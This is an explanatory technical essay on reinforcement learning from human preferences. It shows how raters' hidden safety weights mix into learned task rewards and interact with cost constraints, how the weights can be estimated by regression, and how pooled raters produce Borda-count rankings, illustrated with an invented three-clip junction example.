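# Task Reward and Safety Cost in Human Comparisons of Trajectories, and Whether Instructions Can Separate Them

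## What raters compare, and what reward and cost mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the standard setting, a programmed reward function assigns a number to every step, and training changes the policy to increase the total. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula over a robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

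Raters instead watched two short videos of the agent and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average, and an algorithm worked out a reward function from their answers. With 700 answers per task, simulated robots performed almost as well as they do with the programmed reward. The raters needed no expertise, and people were more consistent at comparing two videos than at scoring each one. But "better" can mean more than one thing. One driver may be better than another because they arrive sooner or because they avoid collisions.

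### From a choice to a score

Each video shows a trajectory segment, or clip, which is a short sequence of the agent's states and actions (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on, up to some length k). In the 2017 experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds. A pairwise comparison is a rater's judgement of which of two clips is better. Raters could also call a tie or say that they could not tell, and the researchers left out the pairs for which raters could not tell.

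To learn anything from such choices one needs an assumption about how they relate to an underlying score. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R(A) be the reward of clip A, added up over its steps. Then

P(rater chooses A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

or, equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A equal R(A) − R(B). Two clips with the same score split the choices evenly. A lead of one point gives the better clip about 73% of the choices, and a lead of three points about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

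The reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to each step of a clip. For each pair in the data, the formula converts these numbers into a probability for the rater's choice. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the predicted rewards. The formula uses only differences between clip scores, so adding the same constant to every clip's score doesn't change the predictions. Comparisons can therefore rank clips and give some information about the gaps between their scores, but they can't determine a zero point.

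The assumption is still standard. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes it as the common way to connect choices with rewards. Some newer methods drop the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) do this by keeping the Bradley–Terry formula but scoring each clip by how much more likely the policy is to take the clip's actions than a fixed reference policy is. Fitting then shifts probability towards the actions in clips that raters chose and away from the actions in clips they rejected.

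Neither route records the rater's reasons. The data consist of two clips and a choice, so anything that influenced the choice also affects the score. Raters in the 2017 study were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen", with a short guide for each task. For the Atari game BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was "very bad". For a four-legged robot called Ant, standing upright came first and speed only broke ties. These instructions were reasonable when the aim was one overall reward, but the resulting score mixes task performance with safety in proportions that nobody chose explicitly.

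Raters can also be asked why they prefer one clip to another. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of clips from a car-racing game, in which the car should cover new track and keep off the grass, and collected a justification with each preference. In their illustrative scheme, a choice counts as a full preference, 1, if the rater rejected the other option as unsafe, and as 0.75 if the reason was an ordinary one, such as progress towards the goal. The choice alone doesn't show which kind of reason the rater had.

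### Reward, cost and the budget

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually track two numbers for a clip. The task reward measures how well it accomplishes the task, leaving safety aside, and the safety cost measures how much unsafe behaviour it contains. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes typical safety costs, such as those for colliding with a solid obstacle, exceeding a speed limit or leaving the permitted region, and some that grow gradually, for instance as an agent rises further above a height limit.

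With r for task reward and c for safety cost at each step, the designer's problem is

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

E is the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later steps count for less. The threshold d is the cost budget, the largest average safety cost the designer allows. The limit applies to an average, so a single drive can exceed it even if the policy complies. Some stricter versions cap the probability that the cost exceeds some level.

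If a designer subtracts a fixed safety penalty from the reward and maximises the result, the agent may still behave unsafely. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. Under a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, adds that no one can know before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe agent, and too large a one may yield an agent that learns nothing.

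A critic can reply that this only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to write the cost function and may write it badly. Ray and colleagues accept this concern, but answer that people's judgements can supply the cost as well as the reward, and that a learned rule against striking humans should carry over from one job to the next. This seems right, but it relies on the human data. If the learned "task reward" already contains a penalty for danger, the constrained problem counts safety twice, once in the objective at a rate the raters set and once in the budget the designer set.

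### Three questions for a rater

The obvious remedy is to ask raters more specific questions, and three are common. In a task-only comparison, the rater picks the clip that does the task better and is told to ignore safety. For a safety label, the rater judges whether a single clip is safe, yes or no. In an overall comparison, the rater picks the better clip, weighing task and safety together, and some papers call the answer a "general preference". Gong and colleagues asked people all three questions in a driving study.

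A safety label cannot replace a comparison, because two clips can both be safe, or both unsafe, and still differ in how well they do the task. A comparison cannot replace a label either, because it lacks a fixed point such as the safety threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats a safety label as a comparison between the clip and an imaginary one whose cost is exactly at the threshold. To label a short clip, someone has to decide where the threshold falls when the budget covers a whole journey. When Gong and colleagues generated artificial labels from known costs, they scaled the threshold down in proportion to the length of the clip, whereas a human rater presumably judges by feel.

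A fourth possible question is which of the two clips is safer. Li and colleagues fit a cost function to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, reversed so that a lower cost makes a clip more likely to be chosen as safer. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar setting, in which the rater says which trajectory in each pair is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless. Gong and colleagues do not use cost comparisons, arguing that these are scarce and expensive to collect.

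All of these designs rest on the hope that a rater can answer the task question without letting safety in.

### What "performance alone" asks for

Suppose a rater scores each clip as its task reward minus λ times its safety cost. The safety weight λ is the amount of task reward that one unit of safety cost cancels. It can be any positive number in an overall comparison, but should be zero in a task-only comparison. A rater who judges performance alone then has no preference between two clips with equal task reward, even if one is far more dangerous, and making a clip more dangerous without changing how well it does the task should never change the rater's answer.

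The distinction between reward and cost is hard to apply because unsafe events often spoil the task too. For example, a car that hits another vehicle halfway across a junction and stops there has had a collision and also failed to reach its destination. A rater could count this as a task failure, a safety failure or both.

Driving simulators used in research tend to count a collision in the task reward, even if they also count it elsewhere. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the documentation of one popular simulator, a crash into another vehicle by default sets the reward for that step to −5, adds a safety cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the car can no longer earn the 10 points for arriving. In another simulator, highway-env, the basic formula has no separate safety cost. Its *Rewards* documentation defines the reward for most environments as a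 speed term minus a collision term. For a junction, highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* sets the reward at up to 1 for high speed, 1 for arrival and −5 for a collision, which again ends the episode.

The definition above separates the task failure in a crash from the safety failure. A car that crashes gets no further than one that stalls at the same spot and moment without touching anything. The lost distance is a loss of task performance in both cases, and a task-only rater should count it. The only remaining difference is the impact, which belongs to safety, so a rater who judges performance alone should be indifferent between the crash and the stall. MetaDrive's default reward fails this test because it deducts five points for the crash but not for the stall. An artificial rater that chose clips by that reward would carry a safety weight even though it was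 programmed to consider only "reward".

So a rater can repeatedly choose against the crashed car and still be obeying the instruction, provided the objection is to the lost progress. What the rater may count also depends on where the clip ends, because a clip that stops at the moment of impact doesn't show the lost progress. The 2017 raters were told to judge only events they saw in the clip. Under their instructions for the Atari games, a clip that began after the agent had died counted as average play, while one that showed the death was "definitely bad". A task-only instruction for driving needs similar rules to specify what the task is, which events count as unsafe, and whether to count delays that an unsafe event causes. The definition of the task can also include safety. Gong and colleagues describe the goal in their junction task as reaching the destination as fast as possible while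 avoiding collisions, and a rater who took that whole sentence as the task would be right to count a crash against the car even apart from the lost progress.

### Three clips

An invented example shows how reward differs from cost. A car can cross a junction in three ways, and the designer has set a cost budget of 2.

| Clip | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 |
| Medium | 9 | 2 |
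| Slow | 7 | 0 |

A policy that always drove like Fast would exceed the budget, one that always drove like Medium would just meet it, and one that always drove like Slow would use none of it. Any two of these clips form a conflict pair, meaning that the clip with more task reward also has more safety cost.

A rater who judges the task alone prefers Fast, which scores 10 against Slow's 7. A safety-minded rater for whom each unit of cost cancels one unit of task reward prefers Slow, because Fast now scores 10 − 4 = 6 and Slow still scores 7. Both raters watched the same videos and neither made a mistake, but a reward model that treats the second rater's choices as evidence about task reward will learn that Slow does the task better.

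How much this matters in practice depends on two quantities that have to be measured. The first is the safety weight λ when people are asked simply which clip is better. The second is the residual safety weight, the part of λ that remains when the instructions tell people to judge only the task.

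## What one rater's mixed comparisons reveal and conceal

A rater with a safety weight of λ won't always choose the clip with the higher score. Write ΔR for clip A's lead over clip B in task reward and ΔC for its lead in safety cost. Then

log-odds of choosing A over B = β(ΔR − λΔC)

The number β measures how consistently the rater picks the higher-scoring clip, and at β = 0 the rater picks at random. A learner that treats comparisons as evidence about the task alone assumes λ = 0, and usually β = 1 as well. The model also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up what happens in it, although some researchers think people judge regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best available one.

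Fast has 3 more task reward and 4 more safety cost than Slow, so with β = 1 the log-odds of choosing Fast are 3 − 4λ. The table shows how often the rater chooses the first clip in each pair, and the λ at which the rater is equally likely to choose either clip.

| Pair | ΔR | ΔC | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Tie at λ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast over Slow | 3 | 4 | 95% | 73% | 27% | 0.75 |
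| Fast over Medium | 1 | 2 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 0.5 |
| Medium over Slow | 2 | 2 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 1 |

A moderate safety weight is easy to miss. At λ = 0.5, the rater still prefers Fast to Slow nearly three times out of four, and a learner that sets λ = 0 will estimate Fast's lead on the task as 1 unit when it is actually 3.

### Why the score cannot be split

A reward model fitted to enough of these choices converges on r − λc, up to the scale factor β and a constant. The model will predict the rater's choices very well, so a good fit is not evidence that it has learned the task reward r.

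At λ = 1, for example, Fast, Medium and Slow score 6, 7 and 7. A rater who cares nothing for safety, but thinks that Fast does the task slightly worse than the other two, could have the same scores and would make the same choices. So would a rater with λ = 0.5 who gives the clips task rewards of 8, 8 and 7. The general rule is that adding m times the cost to the task reward and raising λ by m leaves the score unchanged:

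(r + mc) − (λ + m)c = r − λc

Knowing the cost function exactly doesn't help, so long as the task reward could be any function at all.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β and compare clips of every length, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. But that reward is whatever drove the raters' choices, which here is r − λc.

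The same work shows that perfectly consistent raters reveal only the order of the clips, while inconsistent raters also reveal the size of the gaps between their scores. A consistent rater with λ = 0.4 scores the three clips 8.4, 8.2 and 7, the same order as at λ = 0, so nobody could detect the safety weight from these three pairs. An inconsistent rater with λ = 0.4 picks Fast over Slow 80% of the time, compared with 95% at λ = 0, and someone who already knew the task rewards could infer the weight from that difference. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in the rater's choices.

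Splitting the score therefore requires another kind of information. Lin and Brown (2026) observe in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that earlier methods for learning constraints either assume access to the task reward or collect a separate type of label for each objective. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) took the second approach with language models in *Safe RLHF*, asking people to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Gong and colleagues define each comparison in their formal problem as one made "with respect to reward", and so in effect assume that the instruction works perfectly.

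Watching an expert act is no substitute, at least when the expert is already at the safety limit. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions and a rule that allows the second at most three-quarters of the time. An expert who takes the second action exactly that often would do the same if the action's reward were higher, so the behaviour puts no upper limit on that reward.

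### Training on the mixed score

Suppose the designer trains a policy on the fitted reward without any constraint, so that the agent maximises R − λC. With λ below 0.5, it drives like Fast and incurs a cost of 4, twice the budget of 2. Between 0.5 and 1 it drives like Medium, which happens to meet the budget, and above 1 it drives like Slow. Raters who care about safety can therefore still produce an unsafe policy if they care less than the designer does. The budget doesn't affect which policy the agent learns, so raters with λ = 0.6 would produce Medium even if the designer had wanted a cost of at most 1.

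Suppose the designer asks for task-only comparisons, gets a reward that still contains a residual safety weight ε, and adds a cost constraint during training. Safety is then counted twice, but this often doesn't make the policy too cautious.

Write d for the budget and ν for the fine per unit of cost that training adjusts to meet it, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. With the true task reward, the agent maximises the Lagrangian

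R − ν(C − d) = R − νC + νd

With the contaminated reward it maximises

R − εC − ν(C − d) = R − (ε + ν)C + νd

The residual weight and the fine add up to a single weight on cost, ε + ν. The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which one is best. Let ν* be a fine that solves the true problem. If ε is no larger than ν*, training can settle on a fine of ν* − ε, because the raters' comparisons already supply the remaining ε. The total weight is then ν* again, and the same policy is optimal.

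A direct check confirms this. For any policy, the learner's objective is

R − εC = (R − ν*C) + (ν* − ε)C

The true optimum maximises the first part. The second part is at most (ν* − ε)d for any policy within the budget, and the true optimum reaches that value because it uses the whole budget whenever ν* is above zero, so no policy within the budget can do better than the true optimum.

But fines can't go below zero. If ε exceeds every fine that would solve the true problem, training can't cancel the excess, and the agent uses less of a budget than it should. The lost task reward is at most ε times the unused budget.

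With the three clips and a budget of 2, any fine between 0.5 and 1 makes Medium the best choice, so the residual weight ε does no harm while it is below 1. At ε = 0.3, training gets Medium by adding a fine of between 0.2 and 0.7, and at ε = 0.8 it gets Medium without a fine. At ε = 1, Medium and Slow tie. At ε = 1.2, the clips score 5.2, 6.6 and 7, and the learner picks Slow, giving up 2 units of task reward for safety that the designer didn't ask for.

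How much residual weight is tolerable depends on the budget. With a budget of 3, the best policy drives like Fast half the time and like Medium the other half, for an average reward of 9.5. The fine for that budget is 0.5, so a learner with ε = 0.7 would stick to Medium and lose half a unit of reward. With a budget of 0, only Slow is permitted, so any residual weight is harmless. Designers with strict budgets can therefore tolerate worse separation than those with lenient ones. A budget of 5 needs no fine, and a residual weight below 0.5 is still harmless there, but only because the three clips are so far apart. If the car could choose any speed, even a slight residual weight would usually slow it down.

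The same algebra applies to overall comparisons, with λ in place of ε. If raters weigh safety at 0.8 and the budget is 2, the designer could skip the task-only instruction and still get Medium. Few designers will know this in advance, but they can check after training. If the policy's cost is well below the budget and the fine has fallen to zero, either the task doesn't require more risk or the reward contains too much caution.

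### What the result assumes

The result requires the cost function in the constraint to be correct and to measure the same thing that the raters object to. Li and colleagues give a reason why a cost function learned from comparisons may be incorrect. A model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks clips by cost but can underestimate their average cost. One collision often leads to others, so a few clips have very high costs, which the model tends to miss. A policy can then appear to meet the constraint while breaking it. To correct for this, they push the estimated cost of clips labelled unsafe above the threshold by an extra margin.

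In this situation, a residual safety weight can help. Suppose the learned cost function gives Fast a cost of 2 instead of 4. A learner with a pure task reward will pick Fast, which now appears to fit the budget. If the raters saw the true danger and their comparisons left a safety weight of 0.6 in the reward, Fast scores 7.6 and Medium 7.8, so the learner picks Medium. Relying on this protection would be unwise, since nobody chose its size, but it is a reason not to treat every trace of safety in task-only comparisons as harmful.

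The derivation also assumes strong duality, which means that for some fine, the best policy under the constraint is also optimal for the fined problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for bounded rewards, even though the optimisation problem in reinforcement learning is not convex. The proof requires that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, as Slow does with a budget of 2. Its main step is to show that for any two policies there is a third whose expected reward and cost are a weighted average of theirs. The best achievable reward therefore rises by less and less with each extra unit of budget, and the fine is the slope of reward against budget.

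Strong duality can fail when the designer wants a worst-case guarantee over a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example, in which the duality gap closes when the range is narrowed to a single environment. If a gap remains, the residual weight and the fine are not guaranteed to cancel.

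Even under strong duality, the right fine may not be enough to find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that it learns this. The budget of 3 raises the same difficulty, because with a fine of 0.5, Fast and Medium tie, and the agent has no incentive to divide its time evenly between them. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the fines while the agent operates. The problem arises in constrained training even with a pure task reward, so it doesn't count against the result on residual weight.

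### Goals that one reward cannot express

R − λC produces Medium when λ is between 0.5 and 1, but a single reward of this kind generally cannot rank all policies the way a limit on cost does. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that one such function can rank all policies in the same order as a goal involving several rewards only if the goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. Maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold is not such a goal, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold or none does.

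The clips show why no single λ can reproduce the ranking of a designer with a budget of 2, who ranks Medium above Slow and both above anything over budget. Ranking Medium above Slow requires λ to be below 1, and ranking Slow above Fast requires it to be above 0.75. λ = 0.9 meets both conditions but fails for a car that drives like Fast one time in ten and like Medium otherwise. That car's average reward is 9.1 and its average cost is 2.2, which is over budget, yet it scores 7.12 against 7 for Slow. Every other λ below 1 has the same flaw, because mixing a small enough share of Fast into Medium puts the car over budget but still scores higher than Slow.

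Medium is still the best policy at λ = 0.9, which would be enough if only the best policy mattered. Skalse and Abate concede that some reward can make any single policy optimal, provided that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. But they argue that the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training finds, because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum. Their argument is persuasive for driving, where a slightly over-budget policy is a near miss one would expect from training.

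Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) reached a related conclusion by a different method in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of trajectories. Rewards of the standard form can express many tasks of each kind, but not all.

These limitations apply to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds a running total of cost to the state, so that the reward can penalise a trajectory once it exceeds the cost limit. The reward can then express some constraints on the risk of high-cost trajectories. The method still requires a cost function, which the mixed score doesn't supply.

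### When danger is a veto

Some raters don't trade safety against task performance. They reject any clip in which something dangerous happens, and compare performance only when both clips are safe.

If any cost above zero counts as dangerous, the rater always chooses Slow over Medium and Fast. A weight of λ = 1.5 gives the right order, with scores of 4 for Fast, 6 for Medium and 7 for Slow, but at β = 1 it predicts that the rater will choose Slow over Medium only 73% of the time. A new clip with a task reward of 50 and a cost of 1 would outscore Slow unless λ were above 43. No finite λ fits such a rater, and fitting never converges, because every increase in λ makes the recorded choices more probable.

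A large penalty can come close if the rewards have a known limit. Lin and Brown prove this for groups of raters who pursue different goals but share a view of what is unsafe, and it holds for one rater too. If clips last L steps and the task reward at each step is between −M and M, a penalty of more than 2LM for each unsafe step puts every safe clip above every unsafe one. For clips of 20 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty has to exceed 40.

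This reproduces the veto for clips, where the rater can see what happened, but a policy's outcomes are uncertain. With a penalty of 50, an agent will accept a 5% risk of one unsafe step for 3 units of reward, since the expected penalty is only 2.5. A person who treats danger as a veto would refuse. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses this attitude as an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes an option worse than every safe option. The axiom conflicts with continuity, a standard assumption of expected utility theory that, given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. The paper proves that representing such preferences requires two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward given safety, with the second only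 breaking ties in the first.

Few designers would want this for a car, because the car would delay a trip by any amount to avoid the slightest additional risk. Shakerinava and colleagues note that such goals suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that these cases may be uncommon in practice. But a rater can apply a veto to clips without having thought about what the veto implies for probabilities.

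The veto makes many comparisons useless for learning the task. If half the clips in a collection are unsafe, about half of all random pairs will contain one safe clip and one unsafe one. The rater always chooses the safe clip, no matter how well either clip does the task, so these answers carry no information about task reward. Another quarter of the pairs contain two safe clips and are fully informative. The remaining quarter contain two unsafe clips, and their value depends on how the rater chooses between clips they would reject anyway.

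A learner that treats all of these choices as judgements of the task will score dangerous driving as poor task performance. Safety labels would let researchers find and exclude the uninformative pairs. If those pairs stay in, the veto acts like a residual weight with no upper limit. A constraint added later can't relax it, so the car will drive like Slow whether the budget is 2 or 20.

### Measuring the safety weight

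How large λ is for real raters is an empirical question. It can be answered despite the ambiguity described above if researchers already know both the task reward and the safety cost of every clip, as they can in a simulator. That leaves only two unknown numbers, β and λ. A logistic regression of the choices on ΔR and ΔC estimates

log-odds of choosing A = aΔR + bΔC

where a corresponds to β and b to −βλ, so λ = −b/a.

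Transport economists use the same method to estimate how much people will pay to save an hour of travel. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that they use a ratio because choices determine the coefficients only up to a common scale, which cancels when one coefficient is divided by another. Careful and careless raters can therefore have very different coefficients but the same λ. Hess also shows that rewriting the formula so that the regression estimates the ratio directly gives the same estimate and standard error, although the computation is more sensitive to its starting values.

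*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) similarly recovers reward weights by fitting a linear model to noisy comparisons. For comparisons without noise, it looks for weights that agree with every choice. Applying this second method to λ gives a range instead of a single value. A perfectly consistent rater who prefers Medium to both Fast and Slow must have a λ between 0.5 and 1.

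Suppose raters judge each pair 100 times under the overall instruction. They choose Fast over Medium 50 times and Medium over Slow 73 times, which gives log-odds of 0 and about 1. The first result means β(1 − 2λ) = 0, so λ = 0.5. The second means β(2 − 2λ) = 1, so β = 1. The model then predicts about 73 choices of Fast over Slow, and a count of 95 would suggest that the raters don't have one consistent score for each clip. A count near 73 wouldn't prove that they weigh cost in proportion to its size, because any three scores that fit the first two counts would also predict about 73, so testing proportionality requires more clips.

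How much comparisons reveal about λ depends heavily on which pairs are selected. If one clip is both better at the task and safer, a rater will tend to choose it whatever λ is. Suppose a fourth clip has a task reward of 4 and a cost of 3. Raters choose Slow over it 95% of the time at λ = 0 and 99.8% of the time at λ = 1. For the conflict pair of Fast and Slow, the same change in λ lowers the share choosing Fast from 95% to 27%.

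Conflict pairs are most informative when the two clips are close to a tie. If researchers know β and the rewards, they can estimate λ from 100 comparisons of Fast and Slow with a standard error of about 0.05 when the true value is 0.75, and about 0.12 when it is 0. Pairs with similar task rewards and very different costs are better for detecting a small residual weight. With a difference of 1 in reward and 4 in cost, the standard error at λ = 0 falls to about 0.06. Pairs with equal task rewards are also useful, but on their own they identify only the product βλ.

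ΔR and ΔC must also vary separately across the pairs in the data. If every extra unit of task reward comes with one extra unit of cost, the log-odds are β(1 − λ)ΔR. Consistent raters with β = 1 and λ = 0.5 will then choose with the same probabilities as erratic raters with β = 0.5 who ignore safety. Using only conflict pairs doesn't prevent this unless the ratio of ΔC to ΔR differs from pair to pair.

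Safety penalties in the programmed task reward can also distort the estimate of λ. Suppose a crash in MetaDrive changes the scores only by deducting 5 from the reward and adding 1 to the cost. Raters who perfectly follow a task-only instruction, and so ignore the crash itself, would then appear to have a λ of −5, and raters who consider each crash as bad as losing 5 units of progress would appear to have a λ of 0. Researchers need to remove such penalties from the reward before fitting the regression.

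### Comparing two instructions

Researchers can also show the same pairs under both instructions and compare the log-odds. If β is the same under both, then

task-only log-odds − overall log-odds = β(λ − ε)ΔC

The task reward cancels out of the difference, so this works even when nobody knows how to measure that reward. Suppose raters choose Fast over Slow 27% of the time under the overall instruction and 82% under the task-only instruction. The log-odds are about −1 and 1.5, a difference of 2.5. Fast has 4 more units of safety cost than Slow, so with β = 1 the task-only instruction lowered the safety weight by about 0.63. If a regression estimates the original weight λ at 1, about 0.37 remains. Without a separate estimate of λ, the comparison shows how much the instruction lowered the safety weight but not how much remains.

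β may differ between the two instructions. A narrower question may be easier to answer consistently, or people may find it hard to ignore a crash and answer more erratically. Suppose the instruction doubles β from 1 to 2, so that raters answer more consistently, but doesn't change their safety weight. For raters with λ = 0.5, the log-odds of choosing Fast over Slow go from 1 to 2, and the formula with β = 1 incorrectly shows the weight falling by 0.25. For raters with λ = 1, the log-odds go from −1 to −2, and the formula incorrectly shows the weight rising by 0.25.

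Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned marketing researchers about this problem. More random choices shrink all the coefficients in a logit model, so two groups with identical preferences can produce different estimates. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, made a similar point about reward learning, where researchers often use one default β for comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops. They recommend estimating β for each type of feedback, and found that overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. They studied different types of feedback, not two wordings of one question, but wording may also affect consistency.

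One remedy is to run the full regression under each instruction and compare the two ratios. *Personal preference or system role?* (2026), a survey of British electric-car users about battery swapping, had the same problem with two questions answered on different scales, and used ratios to remove the common factor. Another remedy is to estimate β separately, as Ghosal and colleagues did by giving people a known reward function and asking them to answer according to it.

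When the task reward is unknown, researchers can include pairs in which both clips have the same safety cost. For these pairs, the log-odds are βΔR, whatever the safety weight. If the log-odds for one such pair are 2 under the overall instruction and 4 under the task-only instruction, β is twice as large under the task-only instruction, and halving all the task-only log-odds puts the two sets of answers on the same scale.

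## What happens when raters differ in goals or safety weights

Most projects pool comparisons from many raters and fit one reward model to them, without identifying who made which choice. The model gives each clip a single score, even though some raters may weigh safety heavily while others barely consider it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and, if a dataset combines comparisons made under different instructions, the question the rater was answering.

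### What one reward learns from a mixed pool

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks clips by their Borda count, a measure named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The Borda count of clip A is the probability that a random rater prefers A to another clip B, averaged over all the clips in the collection:

BC(A) = average over B of P(rater chooses A over B)

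A clip that nearly everyone prefers to nearly every other clip has a Borda count close to 1.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted scores put clips in the same order as their Borda counts. If the model predicts that a clip wins less often on average than it does in the data, raising the clip's score improves the fit. At the best fit, each clip's predicted share of wins therefore equals its actual share, which is its Borda count. A clip with a higher score always has a higher predicted share, and so a higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any clip any score.

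The three clips from before are Fast (task reward 10, safety cost 4), Medium (9 and 2) and Slow (7 and 0). Suppose 60% of raters ignore safety, the other 40% share the same positive safety weight, and all raters choose with perfect consistency. The table leaves out each clip's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order.

| Safety weight of the 40% | Their ranking | Borda count: Fast | Medium | Slow | Top clip in the learned reward | Top clip by average score |
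|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | Slow, Medium, Fast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Fast | Medium |
| λ = 0.9 | Medium, Slow, Fast | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Medium | Fast |

The minority gets a less safe result when its members are more cautious. At λ = 2, they rank Slow first, while the majority ranks it last, and Medium gets too little support to beat Fast. At λ = 0.9, they rank Medium first, and Medium wins even though 60% of raters prefer Fast. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a similar example with five people and three colours, in which red wins even though three people like blue best.

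In both rows, the learned favourite differs from the clip with the highest average score across raters, because consistent choices don't show how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college-advice chatbot. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, although the few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

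They also proved that the learned ranking does match the average score if the raters' disagreement about each clip is drawn independently from the same distribution. Differing safety weights break this condition. For example, two raters whose weights differ by 1 disagree by 4 units about Fast and not at all about Slow.

Some inconsistency in the raters' choices helps, as it does with a single rater. If everyone in the first row chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the cautious raters' strong preferences make their choices nearly unanimous. Medium then comes first with a Borda count of 0.56, against 0.52 for Fast and 0.42 for Slow.

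Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. The raters with λ = 2 score Medium at 5 and Fast at 2, so they would do better to answer as if their weight were 0.9.

The ranking also depends on which clips are in the collection. In the second row, adding three near-copies of Fast puts Fast back on top, by 0.54 to 0.52, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues discuss this weakness for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. An agent in training also produces many similar clips. One remedy is to give less weight to clips with many close neighbours.

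How researchers pair the clips also matters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the highest average benefit any policy could give raters with the average benefit they get from the trained policy. The worst-case ratio has no upper limit if the choice of one item in a pair depends on the other. Deliberately collecting conflict pairs is useful for measuring one rater's safety weight, but it creates this kind of dependence.

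### Differences in how raters follow an instruction

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters who interpret an instruction differently may in effect be judging by different objectives. Suppose raters are told to judge the task alone, and 60% obey. If the other 40% ignore the instruction and keep a safety weight of 2, the first row of the table applies and the model ranks the clips correctly by task reward. If they partly obey and keep a weight of 0.9, the model wrongly puts Medium first, so partly following the instruction can distort the ranking more than ignoring it.

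Even in the first row, the gaps between the scores are wrong. The fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, so Fast leads Medium by as much as Medium leads Slow, whereas the true leads are 1 and 2. With a cost budget of 2, a car that drives like Fast half the time and like Slow the other half then gets the same fitted score as one that always drives like Medium, even though it earns half a unit less task reward.

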